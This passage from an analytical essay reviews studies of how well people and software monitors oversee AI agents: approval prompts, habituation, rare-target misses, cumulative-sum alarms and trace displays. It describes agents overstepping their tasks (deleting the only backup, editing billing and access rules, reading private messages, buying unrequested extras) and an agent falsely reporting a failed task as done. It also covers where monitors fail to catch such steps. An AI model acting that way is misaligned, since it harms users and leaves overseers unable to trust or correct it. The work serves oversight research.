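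In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in seven, and would surely have caught more if they had done that. Someone who has stopped reading requests won't notice which ones are delete commands, and so can't give them extra attention.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, too small a difference to rule out chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who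 didn't, 70% against 43%. This difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved without close review.

### Seven oversteps in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport for $35. The other seven went beyond it:

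- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- buying a lounge pass for $25
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had decided beforehand which actions to let through and which to refer to the participant. Participants in the third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

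| | Approve every action | Software refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve each action let through 40.3% of the overreach and about 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. Of the overreaching actions, they allowed the call to the airport 88% of the time and the public post 21% of the time. Excluding the call, which many people would probably welcome, they let through 32% of the overreach.

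The results for the second group are a problem for the idea that software should find the doubtful steps and people should decide whether to approve them. The model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven oversteps, and the participants approved nearly half of the oversteps.

The third group blocked the least, although its members had set the limits themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. The clearest missed chance to block oversteps was in reading private information. A "never" rule there would have blocked both oversteps and nothing necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

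The 66.8% approval rate in this group is high partly because participants who had chosen "never" for a category, and would probably have refused, saw no prompts for it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even with the actions the rules blocked included in the total, 60.4% of the group's overreach went ahead. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was no smaller among those assigned at random.

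Yan's data don't show why people said yes, though some changed their minds. Before the task, participants had answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve such an action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so an overseer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they are stopping.

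### Why the two catch rates differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affects how often people catch a bad step. Some of their results narrow the possible explanations.

Fatigue within a session explains little of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of bad steps even early on. Technical skill doesn't explain it either, because the professional testers did worse than people from outside the software industry.

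Bad steps were much more common in Yan's study. Someone asked to approve every action saw an overstep in seven of 18 prompts, whereas a tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Frequency may matter little once bad steps are common, judging by a rough comparison of Yan's groups. When software chose the prompts, seven of every ten concerned an overstep, but participants were no more likely to refuse oversteps than those asked to approve every action. Neither study tested the larger change, from one bad step in three prompts to one in 50 or more.

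Yan's prompts were also easier to read. "Read your recent bank transactions" describes a consequence in plain English, while a coding agent's prompt usually shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Anthropic calls its test commands clearly dangerous, so a professional who read one should have understood it, though poor readability could still have discouraged the testers from reading.

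People may also take more care with their own property. In a study by Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, some participants played a role while others used their own bank accounts. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports that two-thirds of the role-players ignored every clue that the website was unsafe, compared with a third of those using their own passwords. But according to the study's abstract, which McCormick (2007) posted to a mailing list, 23 of 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords after a picture meant to authenticate the site had disappeared.

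Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argued that taking part in a study makes people ignore warnings more than they would in real life. If so, both 2026 studies may underestimate how many bad steps people catch in their own work. Ownership is a weaker explanation for the difference between the studies, since nobody in either one could lose anything, although Yan's script invited people to imagine that the bank account was theirs.

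Finally, Yan's participants had practised. They had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, five of which described it doing something unrequested, such as buying an optional add-on or reading private messages. The questions covered situations much like six of the seven oversteps. The exception was the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. This is consistent with practice having helped, but the call was also the most harmless of the seven. The participants also had nothing to do but judge the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do.

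An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, researchers could vary whether a dangerous command appears once in every ten prompts or once in every 100, and whether testers see the command itself or a plain description of its effect.

### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something as it keeps recurring. In an experiment much like Anthropic's, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether people notice a change in a dialog box they have already answered many times. They asked people to answer the same dialog box as often as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "yes" button worked, and a line of text counted the dialogs answered so far. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

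Only 14% followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Another group saw the ordinary dialog just 22 times before the change and did no better, at 13%. Among people who had to retype the line before they could press "yes", about 74% noticed at once. The 14% is close to Anthropic's figure only by coincidence, because the tasks were quite different. But most people in the first two groups missed the change even though they were looking straight at the dialog and would have gained by noticing it.

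This experiment had no group that saw only a few dialogs, so it couldn't show how much of the inattention came from repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with such a group. Repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition had no such effect with two designs that made people interact with the changed text.

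People quickly habituate to warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a brain-imaging experiment in which visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings less and less. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

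Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In an online experiment in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before. The researchers attribute this to generalisation rather than fatigue. Such generalisation could help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start, since they had presumably been dismissing dialog boxes for years.

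A rising approval rate can have causes other than habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more and would have found less to comment on. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because every swapped command was dangerous.

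### When bad steps are rare

People are also more likely to miss things when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the classic demonstration in 2005, an experiment in which people searched simulated luggage for targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

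People can miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists doing normal screening missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than those six did.

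Psychologists disagree about what goes wrong:

- Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner.
- Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses by people who had seen the target, and who corrected themselves when given the chance.
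- Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put most of the misses down to drifting attention, after testing 60 people.

The remedy depends on why people approve bad steps. If they approve too hastily, the harness could wait ten seconds before running an approved deletion and offer a cancel button. That would do little for someone whose mind is on something else.

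An approval prompt resembles these screening tasks in that it stays on the screen until the person answers. But reading a command differs from searching a picture, and the effect doesn't appear in every search. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A prompt that makes a dangerous command easy to recognise might also reduce the effect.

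Anthropic's experiment can't separate rarity from habituation. Each harmless prompt makes the dialog more familiar and also makes a dangerous command seem less likely.

### What it costs to catch one bad step

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for a bad step and a person spends five seconds on each prompt. Reviewing 1,000 prompts then takes 83 minutes. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the person must review about 7,350 prompts on average to catch one bad step, which takes about 10 hours. The average reviewing time per catch is t / (b × c), where t is the time per prompt, b is the share of prompts that are bad and c is the catch rate.

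Now suppose that a rule or a classifier lets 950 of the 1,000 steps through and that the bad step is among the 50 that remain. The person can afford to spend 30 seconds on each. If they also catch 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's first group, the figures change a good deal:

| What the person reviews | Prompts per 1,000 steps | Time per prompt | Catch rate | Reviewing time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
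| Every step | 1,000 | 5 seconds | 13.6% | 10.2 hours |
| Every step, late in a long session | 1,000 | 5 seconds | 5% | 27.8 hours |
| 50 chosen steps, no more carefully | 50 | 5 seconds | 13.6% | 31 minutes |
| 50 chosen steps, more carefully | 50 | 30 seconds | 60% | 42 minutes |

Reviewing the 50 steps hastily is the quickest way to catch a bad step, but 86% of bad steps still go ahead. Reviewing them carefully takes 25 minutes per 1,000 steps, less than a third of the time needed to glance at every step, and catches more than four times as many bad steps.

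The calculation assumes, too generously, that the selection never leaves out a bad step. If it left out one in five, careful reviewers would catch 48% of all bad steps at 52 minutes each. They would still catch more than by glancing at every step unless the selection left out more than about three-quarters of the bad ones. If careful review raised the catch rate only to 30%, that threshold would be just over half.

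Whether 10 hours is too much depends on the harm. A company would spend that long to save the only copy of its customer records, but not to save a scratch file. The 60% is the least certain number in the calculation. No study has shown that developers reach it when they get fewer prompts, and bad steps would still be rare, at one in 50.

Some remedies become practical once prompts are few. Retyping a folder's name before deleting it would be intolerable 1,000 times a day but bearable a few times. An employer could also plant fake dangerous commands so that real ones seem less rare. The evidence for this from other fields is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. In an earlier series of experiments, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies,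 bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem in cancer screening, but refusing a harmless command usually delays an agent's user by only a minute or two.

None of these remedies would tell the approver in version A that the folder holds the only backup.

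## Whether trouble shows in the course of the work, and whether people see it

Someone who monitors the whole run can see more than an approver, who sees one command at a time. This helps only if the run shows signs of trouble and the person monitoring it notices them.

Factories have long looked for such signs with statistical process control. Staff measure a process at regular intervals and chart the results to tell a real change from ordinary variation. *CUSUM Control Chart Overview*, part of the manual for the statistics program JMP, gives the example of a machine that fills 8-ounce cans with an oil additive. When the machine works properly, a filled can weighs 8.10 ounces on average. Individual cans vary a little, so the staff need a rule for deciding when the weights mean that something has changed.

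### Two ways to chart a process

Let xᵢ be the weight of can i, μ₀ the average weight when the machine works properly, and σ₀ the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights normally spread around that average. The deviation of each can, in standard deviations, is:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ₀) / σ₀

A Shewhart chart compares each measurement separately with fixed limits, and usually signals a change when yᵢ is above 3 or below −3. If the weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a properly working machine produces a can outside these limits with probability p = 0.0027. False alarms therefore occur on average once every 1/p cans, or about every 370, as Quality Gurus' *Every control chart eventually gives you a signal* explains.

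A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. To detect an increase, it starts at C₀ = 0 and uses the formula:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The chart signals when Cᵢ exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k from every deviation stops ordinary variation from building up, and the sum never falls below zero. A second sum tracks decreases in the same way. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets k at half the shift the staff want to detect quickly, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm rate.

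Suppose wear in the machine raises the average weight by one standard deviation. Nearly every can still falls within the Shewhart limits. The chance that a can exceeds them rises only to about 0.023, so the average delay is 44 cans. In the cumulative sum, each can now adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and with h = 5 the chart signals after about ten. JMP gives these average numbers of measurements before a signal:

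| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The cumulative sum chart detects all of these small shifts sooner, and it also gives fewer false alarms.

The cumulative sum chart is worse than the Shewhart chart at detecting a single large error. If one can is four standard deviations too heavy and the rest are normal, the Shewhart chart signals at once. The cumulative sum rises from zero to 3.5, stays below its limit, and then shrinks. Large single errors and slow drift therefore need different detectors, and a factory can run both on the same measurements.

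### Charting the database move

The deletion at step 41 of version A is a single large error. A check on each step separately is the right kind of detector for it, as long as the check happens before the command runs and measures something relevant. The number of files deleted might look ordinary, but the number of complete copies of the original records would stand out because it would fall to zero.

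Version B is slow drift, but a cumulative sum detects it only if the company charts a suitable quantity. Suppose software scores each step by how unusual it is. The steps that change billing, the shared library, the sales report and the login service each score two standard deviations above average, and all the others are average. The sum rises to 1.5 at step 22 and returns to zero three ordinary steps later, long before the agent edits the library at step 35. The scores of the four unusual steps would never accumulate.

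The company could instead chart how many things the agent has changed outside the two servers, a count that never falls. It rises to 1 at step 22, 2 at step 35, 3 at step 44 and 4 at step 53. Suppose the company expects zero and treats each change as one standard deviation. The count first exceeds the Shewhart limit of 3 at step 53, when the agent loosens the access rule. The cumulative sum grows by 0.5 at every step from step 22 and passes 5 at step 32, when billing is still the only thing to put back.

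The scale in this example is arbitrary, and a real one would be hard to choose because an agent's work has no stable baseline. The filling machine does the same thing thousands of times, so the staff can learn its normal average and spread. An agent explores, then copies, then tests, and what is normal changes with each phase, so a rise in failed commands may only mean that testing has begun.

The formulas also assume that the measurements are independent, but an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. False alarms would be frequent even with a perfect baseline. A Shewhart chart that averages one false alarm per 370 points would give at least one in about 15% of 60-step runs.

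### What software finds in a run

Tests of software monitors provide some evidence that a series of steps contains information that single steps lack. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave agents harmful jobs, such as disabling a firewall, and had a second language model check their actions step by step. These monitors detected 77% of the harmful jobs on average. They did better on harmful requests that needed only a text answer, probably because a single action on a computer is often ambiguous. For example, someone copying a folder of pictures may be making a backup or stealing them.

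Tian and colleagues then tried a monitor that summarised each interaction and combined the summaries into a report on the whole pattern, which improved detection by up to 13%. The detection rates cover only harmful jobs, so they don't measure how often the monitors would have flagged innocent work. The users in these tests had also asked for the harm, unlike in the database move, where the request is innocent.

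The monitors usually did better when they could also read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning. But in one case, an agent had orders to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged the job, while one that also saw the reasoning took it for a legitimate stress test.

*CURA* applies a cumulative sum to agents. It tested an agent on 361 desktop tasks, and the agent failed 71. A separate program read the screenshots, actions, timings and written reasoning from each run. At every step, the program combined six measurements into a score, including how much text the agent had produced, how much the next screen differed from what would be expected from successful runs, and how often the agent had recently written phrases like "not working". The program subtracted 0.5 from this score, added the result to a running sum and raised an alarm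 when the sum passed a threshold.

The researchers dealt with the missing baseline by calculating one from the same agent's successful runs. They also used successful runs to set the threshold, according to how many false alarms they were willing to accept:

| Share of successful runs allowed to trigger an alarm | Share that did | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
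| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

In a stricter test that used separate runs for fitting, calibration and testing, the share of failures the program caught was three to five percentage points lower. The program is still useful, because the agent itself never reported a failure. The agent's notes often contained signs of trouble. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles," and then declared the task done.

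Much of this signal is the length of the run, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. At the 10% setting, an alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for the full program in the stricter test. An overseer who estimates how long a task should take, and checks on it when it runs over, could get much of the benefit without special software.

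The course of the work did add information, however. The researchers calculated a risk score at several stages and checked how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 69% before the agent's first action, 81% by step 15 and 84% with the whole run. A language model that judged a single screenshot did no better than chance.

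The alarm worked best when the agent struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks. The failures it missed mostly ended quickly, without much repetition. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about formatting, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the error. The alarm would probably miss Version B too, because the agent works steadily and completes the move.

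The baseline also became outdated when the agent changed. When the researchers applied the same threshold to an agent with a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A company would have to recalibrate the alarm each time it updated its agents.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the agent fails. In this experiment, where a fifth of the runs failed, about three in five alarms at the 10% setting would be real. If only 2% of runs failed, about one in nine would be real. An overseer could then easily get used to dismissing alarms, as people do with approval prompts.

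When an alarm of this kind goes off, it is better to check the run than to stop it. Stopping every run at the alarm would have lowered the agent's success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of those runs were going to succeed. In another test, the researchers repeated 70 failed tasks and had the alarm call in a stronger model, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. The alarm went off in 38 of these runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded, though some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Because the overseer was software, the test doesn't show whether a person would have known what to correct. The alarm would give that person little help, since the measurements could not predict which failures a better plan would fix.

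### What people find in a trace

People have to find the trouble in a record they can read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft ran three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and shows its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

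In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together made mistakes on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

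The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when it held only two, and the participant believed the log. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. They found the trace long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back."

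The second study tested three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, judged answers that the agent had already produced:

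| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These differences are weak evidence about the displays, because each display came with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The participants' explanations are more informative. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same.

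A reasonable process is only weak evidence that the answer is right. An agent can open the right page on the right website and still misread the price, and a flowchart would show the visit but not the misreading. Overseers who judge a run by its pace, scope and amount of backtracking face the same problem, since orderly work can contain a serious mistake. An odd process is still a good reason to investigate, and participants did sometimes find errors by looking at the process. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required.

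For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. When they caught an error, it took them 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the trace, although with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 4.2 with the trace to 4.6 with the new display on a seven-point scale. The increase was largest when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8.

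The results for the new display are a little worse than they look, because it didn't help people catch more errors. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected. With the new display, people were also more confident about the errors they missed.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside requirements contributed to this. They filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. Software that built a checklist from the trace could easily make the same mistake. Check marks based on independent evidence, such as a count of the records on both servers, might justify the confidence they produce, but the study didn't test them.

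Everyday users would probably catch fewer than 13 in 24 wrong answers. One participant admitted that they "can shut [their] brain off when using these systems." In the study, though, participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes for each and could use a browser. Many redid the task themselves, which may also have hidden a real difference between the displays.

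### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

An overseer who follows the work as it happens might notice things that are hard to find in the record afterwards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 16 websites, each containing a different manipulative design. One had a pre-ticked consent box, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording. Letting it play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping it counted as disagreeing.

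People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone. For example, avoidance of the ticked box rose from 33% to 80%, and of a confusingly worded question from 45% to 82%. Everybody avoided four of the tricks under both conditions, and avoidance of the remaining two fell. (The paper's own count of 14 improvements includes the four ties.)

This result is partly due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Under oversight, the average avoidance rate was 98% for those 11 tricks. For the five that the agent asked about, it was 54%, compared with 33% when people worked alone. Oversight still seems to have helped with those five, but each of these rates comes from only about a dozen people.

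How participants intervened supports one of the arguments for trajectory monitoring. They usually objected at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They often avoided a trick this way without recognising it, so an overseer may not need to diagnose a problem to stop it. But participants lost nothing by objecting, and someone who wanted the trash bags the agent was buying would have been slower to skip the task.

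Watching also narrowed what people saw. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched the agent do and 59% of those they did themselves, a modest difference. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and some participants followed only the plan.

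This narrowing would be especially harmful in version B. An overseer who looks only where the agent is working will keep checking whether the latest repair is sound, and may never ask whether the agent should have touched the billing system at all.

### Choices that the agent never mentioned

Participants in the trace studies liked seeing lists of the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the researchers had written those lists by hand, which nobody could do for every run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests whether software could write them instead. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, contains 300 cases from software development in which an agent or a program departs from what the user asked for or settles something the user left open.

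The cases come in three sets of 100:

- In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's specification. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer covers.
- In another, they changed five behaviours in each program without causing any of its existing tests to fail. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might now accept answers with a similar meaning.
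- The last set uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor gets the record only up to that objection and has to identify the decision.

The real sessions come closest to an overseer's situation. Eight language models read the raw records and pointed to the right evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. The researchers had told them that every session contained an important unconfirmed decision, an advantage an overseer wouldn't have. But the models ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, and they might do better with more reasoning.

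Three of the models did worse on longer sessions, finding the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third but only 42% of the longest third. Long sessions may also differ from short ones in other ways, but they are the hardest for people to read for themselves.

Rearranging the record helped somewhat. When a program grouped each of the user's requests with the actions and replies that belonged to it, all eight models found the right evidence more often, in 37% to 61% of sessions. For the database move, this grouping would put the edit to the billing system next to a request that never mentions billing.

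False alarms were a problem too, though much more for some models than for others. For a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't, and asked three of the models which were which:

| Model | Raw record: real cases flagged | Raw record: false alarms | Grouped record: real cases flagged | Grouped record: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
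| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its alarms were almost useless. GLM-5.3 with the grouped record did best. If one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, it would flag about 20 of every 100 sessions, and about five of those would contain such a decision. A user might accept that for work on a production database, where losing five minutes to a false alarm matters little. In everyday coding, users would soon start dismissing the alarms automatically.

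The benchmark also relies on users' objections to identify which decisions mattered in real sessions, so it leaves out any that no user noticed. The change to the billing system could easily have been one of those.

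## How experience changes what overseers look at

An engineer who has moved many databases might stop at an edit to the billing system that a newcomer would scroll past. Supporters of trajectory monitoring expect people who work with agents to learn in a similar way, over hundreds of sessions, when to look and when to step in. Their main evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own users.

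### What Anthropic counted

The researchers analyzed 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build on its models, but could not link these calls into whole trajectories. They could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, their second source of data. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the material themselves, so Claude sorted and rated it.

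In the Claude Code data, a turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the only reason for it.

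The researchers then compared users by how many sessions they had completed:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It sees the two trends together as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

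The API data show a similar pattern. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Other reasons for the extra interruptions

Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. People interrupt more on complex tasks, but this probably doesn't explain the whole rise. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study on its blog, users interrupted 7.1% of turns on the most complex tasks. Experienced users interrupted more than that across all their work, at about 9% of turns. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

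Anthropic also mentions that Claude Code's default setting at the time was manual approval. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing one, and refusals aren't counted as interruptions. Once that person lets the agent run freely, the same objection is counted as an interruption.

The setting probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions. As the share of free-running sessions rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rose from 5% to 9% of turns. If the setting alone determined how often people interrupt, and sessions under both settings had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in free-running sessions and only 1% in the others, which is a very large gap.

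Longer turns may also contribute to the rise, since a ten-minute turn gives the user more opportunity to interrupt than a 30-second one. If people interrupted at a steady rate per minute of the agent's work, turns about 1.8 times as long would account for the entire rise. Interruptions per hour of work would be a fairer measure than interruptions per turn.

Finally, the experienced users may have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. From their first week, these users may have preferred to let the agent run and interrupt it. Following the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from who keeps using the product.

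Together, these explanations could account for the rise even if nobody is watching more attentively. But the figures are evidence against the worst interpretation, that experienced users switch off approval and then stop intervening.

Most new users now start in auto mode by default, so their behavior provides another test of the effect of experience. If they already interrupt about 9% of turns, the setting matters more than experience.

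### What an interruption shows

Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions, and as many completed turns, by the apparent reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
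| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first two reasons for interrupting suggest that something was going wrong, and the user may have forgotten to include the missing context in the request. Nearly a fifth of the interruptions came from people who had what they needed, wanted to take over or had changed their minds.

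A count of interruptions doesn't show whether each one was right, or how often somebody should have interrupted and didn't. In version B, an overseer might stop the agent at step 10 because the copying seems slow, then let it change billing, the sales report and the login service. That would still count as one interruption.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may be a good sign when the agent makes fewer mistakes. But if a rise among customers can also be a good sign, the number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

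People also return to the work when the agent itself stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the summary reposted by The Greek Courier. Cosmic reports that Claude asked on 16.4% of turns in these tasks. Anthropic regards these stops as a form of oversight, but cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

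An agent that asks when it is unsure won't ask about a mistake it is confident about, so in versions A and B it has no obvious reason to consult anyone at the step that matters.

### What experts notice

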